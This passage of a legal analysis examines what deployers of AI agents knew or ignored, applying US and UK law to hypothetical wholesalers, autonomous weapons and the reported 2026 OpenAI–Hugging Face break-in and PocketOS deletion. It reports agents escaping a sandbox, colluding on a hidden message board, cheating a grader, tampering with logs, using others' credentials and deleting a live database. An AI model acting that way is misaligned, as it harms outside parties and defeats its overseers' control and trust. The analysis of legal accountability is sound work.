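The table applies these laws to Reed, to the careless wholesaler, and to the careful wholesaler whose agent found a rival's password in a forgotten email, assuming that each law applies where they do business. In every row except the one on the False Claims Act, the agent has entered the rival's portal. In that row, their state of mind concerns a false invoice to the government.

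| Law | Mental state required | Reed: 70% sure, deletes logs unread | Careless: saw a one in three risk | Careful: banned such logins, missed the email |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| § 1030(a)(2) | Intent as to the unauthorized access | Guilty if the jury infers that he meant the agent to log in; otherwise unsettled | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| § 1030(a)(5)(B), if the portal crashes | Intent as to the access, recklessness as to the damage | The same, if he also saw the risk of a crash | Not guilty | Not guilty |
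| California Penal Code § 502 | Knowledge | Probably guilty, if 70% is a high probability | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Intent to secure access, and knowledge that it is unauthorized | Doubtful | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| False Claims Act | Knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard | Liable | Probably liable | Not liable |
| California negligence suit, with § 1714.46 | Lack of ordinary care | Liable, if the rival can recover for its kind of loss | Liable, on the same condition | Liable only if a reasonable business would have searched the mailbox |
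| Slabe's offense, if extended to deployers and the harm is large enough | None, but reasonable precautions are a defense | Guilty | Guilty | Probably acquitted |
| Strict civil liability, if extended to deployers | None | Liable | Liable | Liable |

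## Ignored warnings and earlier incidents

The cases of Reed and the other wholesalers cover only their state of mind when they launched the agent. But an agent may run for months, and its deployer learns things during that time. A wholesaler that was careless in May can be reckless in June because of what it has learned, even if it hasn't changed the agent's settings.

### Before a warning, after it and after the decision to continue

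Suppose the wholesaler knows only that agents sometimes misbehave, and on Monday its agent enters a rival's portal with a password that everyone had forgotten. At that point the wholesaler is at most negligent. On Tuesday the rival complains. Receiving a complaint is not an offense, and under *Farmer* a reasonable response, such as deleting the password, should protect the wholesaler from a finding of recklessness even if the agent breaks in again.

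On Wednesday the wholesaler starts another run with the password still in the file. The company now knows about a particular agent, password and portal, so a prosecutor no longer needs published error rates to show what the company expected.

How much the complaint should change those expectations depends on the agent's history. Say the wholesaler starts out 90% confident that the agent uses stray passwords in only 1 task out of 1,000, and sees a 10% chance that it does so in half its tasks. The chance of a break-in on any one task is then about 5%. If the agent breaks in on its first task, the higher rate becomes about 98% likely, and the chance of a break-in on the next task rises to 49%. If the same break-in comes after 999 clean tasks, the higher rate is practically ruled out, and the chance for the next task is about 0.1%. Deployers don't make these calculations, but a jury should still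 ask whether the incident looked like a habit or a fluke, and often the only way to tell is to investigate.

### The weapon user who doesn't ask

In *I Plead Ignorance* (2026), the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik examines the choice to remain ignorant among people who use autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. He argues that modern AI is so unpredictable and unintuitive that its users have more opportunities to remain ignorant of the danger to civilians, even after the weapon has killed civilians once. He works through targeting scenarios and then models how the user's state of mind changes as the user hears of the earlier incident and decides whether to inquire.

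An example with invented figures shows why a user might prefer not to investigate an earlier incident. After a strike kills farmers, the user thinks there is a 50% chance that the weapon mistakes tractors for military vehicles. If it does, the next strike in farmland has a 90% chance of hitting civilians. If the first strike was a fluke, the chance is 2%.

| What the user does after the incident | Chance that the next strike hits civilians, as the user sees it | The user's position if the strike goes ahead |
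| --- | --- | --- |
| Inquires and finds the fault | 90% | Close to knowledge |
| Inquires and finds no fault | 2% | Little to answer for |
| Doesn't inquire | 46% | Aware of a serious risk, but probably short of knowledge |

If a user intends to strike again regardless of what an inquiry finds, inquiring can only hurt them. Kwik calls this a perverse incentive, because users can avoid criminal liability by neglecting their duties to monitor their weapons and to analyze battles afterward.

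The willful blindness rule doesn't fully remove the incentive. At 46%, the user doesn't have the belief in a high probability that *Global-Tech* requires. A Canadian court might convict, since a suspicion strong enough to show the need for an inquiry is sufficient there. Recklessness would easily cover the user, but the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, so the gap varies between courts. The Rome Statute is harsher on commanders. Article 28 can make them liable for their soldiers' crimes if they should have known about them, but it was written with human subordinates in mind.

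The incentive affects only someone who would keep using the weapon despite a bad finding. A user who would repair or withdraw it benefits from investigating, because fixing the fault saves lives and is also the best defense. The wholesaler could check in minutes and fix the problem by deleting one line, so declining to check is harder to explain than it would be for a soldier under fire. Lawmakers could reverse the incentive by punishing people who fail to investigate after a known incident, which would fit Sarch's view that people who suspect harm have a duty to find out.

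### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox without direct internet access. To measure the models' full abilities, it left out the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its public products.

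The agents could reach one shared internal service, which supplied them with software packages. They left notes for one another on it and exploited flaws in it to get onto the internet. Some then guessed that Hugging Face held answers to their test. They found other people's login credentials exposed online and used them, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to take over some of its servers between July 11 and 13.

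The test encouraged this. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Many agents already had the answer the grader checked for, but after reading the test's public paper and code, they wrongly believed they also had to prove they had used the intended method. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the extra effort did not improve their scores.

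METR, the evaluator, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of their findings, reports that within four hours the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned channel. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* adds that about 90% of the agents active on the channel when the attack began took part, and that 95% of the participants ran an unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

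These findings are better evidence of what the agents did than of what people knew. According to METR's account of its method, reproduced by beSpacific (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined as the scope of the incident. Most of the evidence about May and June therefore comes from OpenAI, which has reasons both to be candid and to present its staff's decisions favorably.

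### The warnings in order

In the table, "admitted" means that OpenAI itself has described the event. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit that sued OpenAI in September, alleges the rest. The May 11 paper is public, and *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (Voss, 2026) summarizes it.

| Date | Warning | Who could have seen it | What OpenAI did | Status |
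| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 8–13 | Agents in training try to get around limits on internet access and start leaving notes for each other; one uses a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential | Anyone reading the training records | No response that OpenAI describes | Admitted |
| May 11 | A paper on ExploitGym reports that 90 of one model's 210 wins came through flaws outside its assignment | OpenAI, whose staff helped write it | Later ran the test without its usual filters | Public |
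| About May 26 | Agents get onto the internet through the package service | An internal team, which saw an agent use the message board and saw forbidden internet access | No response that OpenAI describes | Admitted |
| May and June | Agents attack RubyGems, a code-sharing site, and get into Australian government websites | Unclear, since the incidents became public after July | Unclear | Alleged |
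| June 26 | Agents gain administrator control of the package service | Anyone checking its administrator accounts | Found the evidence on July 5 | Admitted |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious traffic | On-call responders, who trace it to ExploitGym agents using a message board and moving through the network | Responders advise that the test need not stop | Admitted |
| July 4–5 | Agent activity crashes the package service | Incident responders, who find that someone has taken administrator control | Takes the service offline, revokes credentials, rebuilds it and tells its maker about the flaw | Admitted |
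| July 7 | None | The people who decided to restart | Resumes cyber testing | Admitted |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet by a new route and rebuild the message board | Anyone reading the agents' records | Nothing until July 19 | Admitted |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a break-in | Everyone | Asks Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data | Admitted |
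| July 19–20 | An alert flags unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | Security staff | Stops the test, connects it to the break-in and informs Hugging Face | Admitted |

Two of these entries conflict with OpenAI's general explanation. The company says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance. But its on-call responders had identified an "improvised message board" on June 27. Either the finding never reached those leaders, or it did and they did not see why it mattered. A plaintiff would most want the June 27 messages, which could show whether the leaders were told.

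Both plaintiffs allege more than the table shows. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes LASST's theory that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were "running amok". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack. "Ignored" suggests recklessness, while "missed" suggests negligence at most.

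### The nonprofit's suit

LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers without permission or caused someone or something else to, took or used data, and introduced a "computer contaminant". All of these are offenses under California Penal Code § 502.

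LASST can't sue under § 502 directly, because the statute gives that right to the owner or lessee of the computer, and Hugging Face has not joined the suit. LASST relies instead on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs challenge unlawful or unfair business practices. A practice can be unlawful because it violates another statute, but the plaintiff must then prove the mental state that statute requires. For the part of the case based on § 502, LASST therefore has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

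According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST alleges that the agents themselves "knowingly" broke in, and that OpenAI employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

One of the agents wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized", and carried on. Courts impute people's knowledge rather than software records, so a court would probably ask what anyone at OpenAI knew. Nobody appears to have read the agents' notes at the time.

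LASST also cites Civil Code § 1714.46, which bars the defense that the AI acted alone. Losing that defense doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI knew, though. OpenAI might also dispute whether the section applies, since it concerns AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, and the agents broke into computers that weren't the plaintiff's.

LASST's own injury is the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public instead of doing other work. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held, in a case between a doctors' association and the insurer Aetna, that staff time an organization diverts to counter an unfair practice can be enough for it to sue, as long as that time wasn't spent simply preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI can still argue that LASST chose to hold briefings about an event that had not harmed it.

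LASST's other theory is that leaving outsiders to bear the consequences of OpenAI's risky decisions is an unfair business practice, regardless of what anyone knew. LASST is seeking court orders rather than damages. One order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, either itself or through agents. OpenAI called the break-in serious but said the suit was "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

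### California's suit

The state sued in the same court in November under the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance. It seeks an injunction, civil penalties and abatement (an order to remove the danger). Its case depends much less on any single break-in. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be destructive and deceptive, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and assured the public that its testing was strictly controlled. The state therefore calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects talk of rogue AI.

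The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, broke its own internal policies and withheld details from investigators. The state writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. But according to OpenAI's report, its own alert came first, on July 19, and contact with Hugging Face the next day revealed the connection.

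| Claim | Who brings it | What the plaintiff must prove about OpenAI's state of mind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlawful practice, based on § 502 | LASST | Knowledge, or willful blindness if the court accepts it as a substitute |
| Unfair practice | LASST and, in broader terms, California | None; courts look at the practice and the harm it does |
| Misleading the public about safeguards | California | None; it is enough that the statements were likely to deceive |
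| Public nuisance | California | Disputed; probably knowledge of the danger, but not of a particular break-in |

The nuisance entry draws on a 2017 lead paint case in which a California appeals court required proof that manufacturers promoted the paint knowing it was hazardous, but not that they knew which children it would poison. If a court applied that standard here, the kind of general knowledge that was insufficient in *Tiffany* would be enough. OpenAI would answer that paint on a wall is a continuing danger, whereas the company shut down the test and rebuilt the system.

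### Did anyone believe that a break-in was likely?

Only the § 502 claim requires willful blindness. If a California court adopts the *Global-Tech* test, LASST must prove both of its requirements, starting with the defendant's belief that there was a high probability that the relevant fact existed.

The best argument for willful blindness combines what different people knew before the tests restarted. By late May, one team had seen agents break the rules to get onto the internet. By June 27, responders knew that agents were coordinating and moving through the internal network. By July 5, others knew that someone had taken control of the service between the agents and the internet. OpenAI restarted the tests two days later. Anyone who had all these facts would have expected the agents to get out again, and agents trained in hacking might well hack something once they did. It shouldn't matter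 whether anyone could have predicted the target, because § 502 protects any computer.

Earlier warnings and incidents can establish willful blindness only if one person knew all the relevant facts or the court pools what the teams knew, as in *Bank of New England*. Pooling is hard to reconcile with a requirement that somebody actually held the belief.

OpenAI's best answer is that the people who restarted the tests believed the agents would be contained. They had blocked the known routes, and three early attempts by agents to reach outside addresses after the rebuild had failed. Agents got out on July 8 and 9 through flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about. Voss, a software developer who is not a lawyer, adds in OpenAI's defense that nobody there told the models to go near Hugging Face, or knew that Hugging Face was involved until the break-in was over. On the admitted facts, OpenAI has the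 stronger position, because people who think they have closed the escape routes do not believe that an agent will very probably get out.

The defense is weaker for earlier events. If the RubyGems attack happened in May, as LASST alleges, and someone at OpenAI learned of it then, the company would have known that its agents attack outsiders. The date OpenAI learned of those incidents could therefore matter more than the date they occurred.

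### Did OpenAI avoid finding out?

LASST's evidence of avoidance is even weaker. OpenAI had monitoring tools, its staff investigated when the tools raised alerts, and it published an account that its opponents now quote. Letting the June test continue was risky, but it didn't hide anything from OpenAI, whereas HTC allegedly ordered employees not to read patents.

A better argument concerns the missing filters. They detect dangerous activity as well as block it, so removing them also meant losing the warnings. OpenAI had a good reason to stop the filters from blocking anything, since blocking would have spoiled the measurement, but that doesn't explain why they couldn't run without blocking and alert someone. If an engineer proposed this and a manager refused because the alerts would be awkward to have on file, LASST would have a serious case.

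OpenAI also was not monitoring the agents' written reasoning in most research runs, having mainly done so for coding agents used by its staff. It now says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, which is damaging in a negligence case. Under *Luvdarts*, though, failing to extend monitoring to a new area is not by itself a deliberate step to avoid the truth.

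The published facts don't meet either requirement for willful blindness. LASST would need internal messages showing that someone suspected outside break-ins and chose not to look. A court order for documents could produce those messages, or could confirm that several teams each had part of the information and didn't talk to each other.

### Was it reckless to restart?

Recklessness fits the dates much better. The crucial decision is the restart on July 7.

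The plaintiffs can argue that by then OpenAI's responders knew the risk from experience, because agents taking the same test had just seized part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The company treated the episode as a software flaw and patched it, but kept the persistent model, the unsolvable tasks and the connection to the package service. An agent that had found one way around an obstacle was likely to look for another. Waiting would have meant a delay of days, and the people who could have been harmed were strangers who had no say. Voss adds that the May paper had found that, with the filters on, the model never got past looking around and was stopped before it used any tool in 88.2% of runs.

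OpenAI can argue that its response met the standard in *Farmer*. Within two days it took the service offline, revoked the credentials, closed the routes it had found and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The test also has a real purpose, since developers need to know how dangerous a model is before they release it. Voss reports that others have compared it to a crash test, where removing the car's brakes doesn't make the crash a crime. The comparison holds only while the test is contained, and by July 7 OpenAI had reason to doubt its containment.

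After July 20, OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment, put every workload in a stronger sandbox and at first denied all outbound access. These steps suggest that more was possible earlier, but California's Evidence Code generally bars plaintiffs from using precautions taken after an event to prove negligence or culpable conduct, partly so that companies won't hesitate to take them. The plaintiffs would have to show from earlier documents that someone had already thought of these steps.

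The admitted dates support the charge strongly, but it also depends on what the people who approved the restart understood. If they knew that the agents had coordinated and got out in May, restarting with the same model and the same service was probably reckless. If they thought they were repairing an ordinary crash and an ordinary security hole, they may only have been negligent. OpenAI concedes in hindsight that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but does not say who had seen them. The on-call staff's decision on June 27 raises the same question on a smaller scale. They knew the agents were moving through the network, and their reason for thinking the test could go on would show whether they had considered anyone outside it.

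Even a clear finding of recklessness would not satisfy § 502. It would mainly help the unfairness and nuisance claims, which do not require proof of recklessness, because a judge would consider it when deciding how much relief to order.

OpenAI's position has been different since July 21. It has called the break-in a "warning shot", and its leaders now know in detail how such agents behave with the filters off. By July 25 it had stopped all work on the model responsible. If it ran a similar test again with a similar connection, it could no longer say that nobody had recognized the risk from the facts available. This also makes LASST's requested order, which would forbid OpenAI to "knowingly" cause break-ins, more sensible than it first appears. The order adds little to what § 502 already forbids, but it governs future conduct, and LASST could easily prove for any later test the knowledge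 it has trouble proving for July.

### PocketOS and the next launch

Most deployers have no incident responders or research logs. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, is more typical. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups within seconds. According to founder Jer Crane, the agent was doing a routine job when it found an access token in an unrelated file, and nobody at the company knew that the token allowed deletions.

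On that account, PocketOS did not know of the danger and had not avoided learning about it. A business that gives an agent access to its files should probably check what passwords and tokens they contain, so a customer who lost bookings might argue negligence, but recklessness would require more. Crane could have read about earlier accidents, such as one in 2025 when an agent from the software company Replit deleted an investor's database. Those reports would have given him only general knowledge of the risk, though, and his agent reached the database through a token whose powers he had misunderstood.

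If PocketOS ran an agent the week after the accident with the same kind of token in the same place, its founder would know the exact danger. Deleting the company's own data is seldom a crime, but wiping out customers' records despite that knowledge would be reckless. A competitor that had only read about the accident would fall between a company with no warning and PocketOS, and would come closer to recklessness if it recognized its own setup in the description and didn't change it.

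The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. On that view, PocketOS deleted its own database, and a company whose agent deceives customers has deceived them itself. This leaves open what the company knew, but for much of the FTC's work that doesn't matter, because the agency can obtain an order against a deceptive practice without proving intent.

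To get civil penalties for a violation of one of its rules, such as the rule against fake reviews, the FTC must show under the FTC Act that the company had actual knowledge or "knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". Implied knowledge is easier to prove than willful blindness because the FTC doesn't have to show that the company believed anything or took steps to avoid the truth. A shop whose agent writes glowing reviews of its own products might escape penalties the first time. But if a customer had already emailed a complaint about the reviews and the shop hadn't opened it, a court could find that the shop's knowledge was fairly implied.
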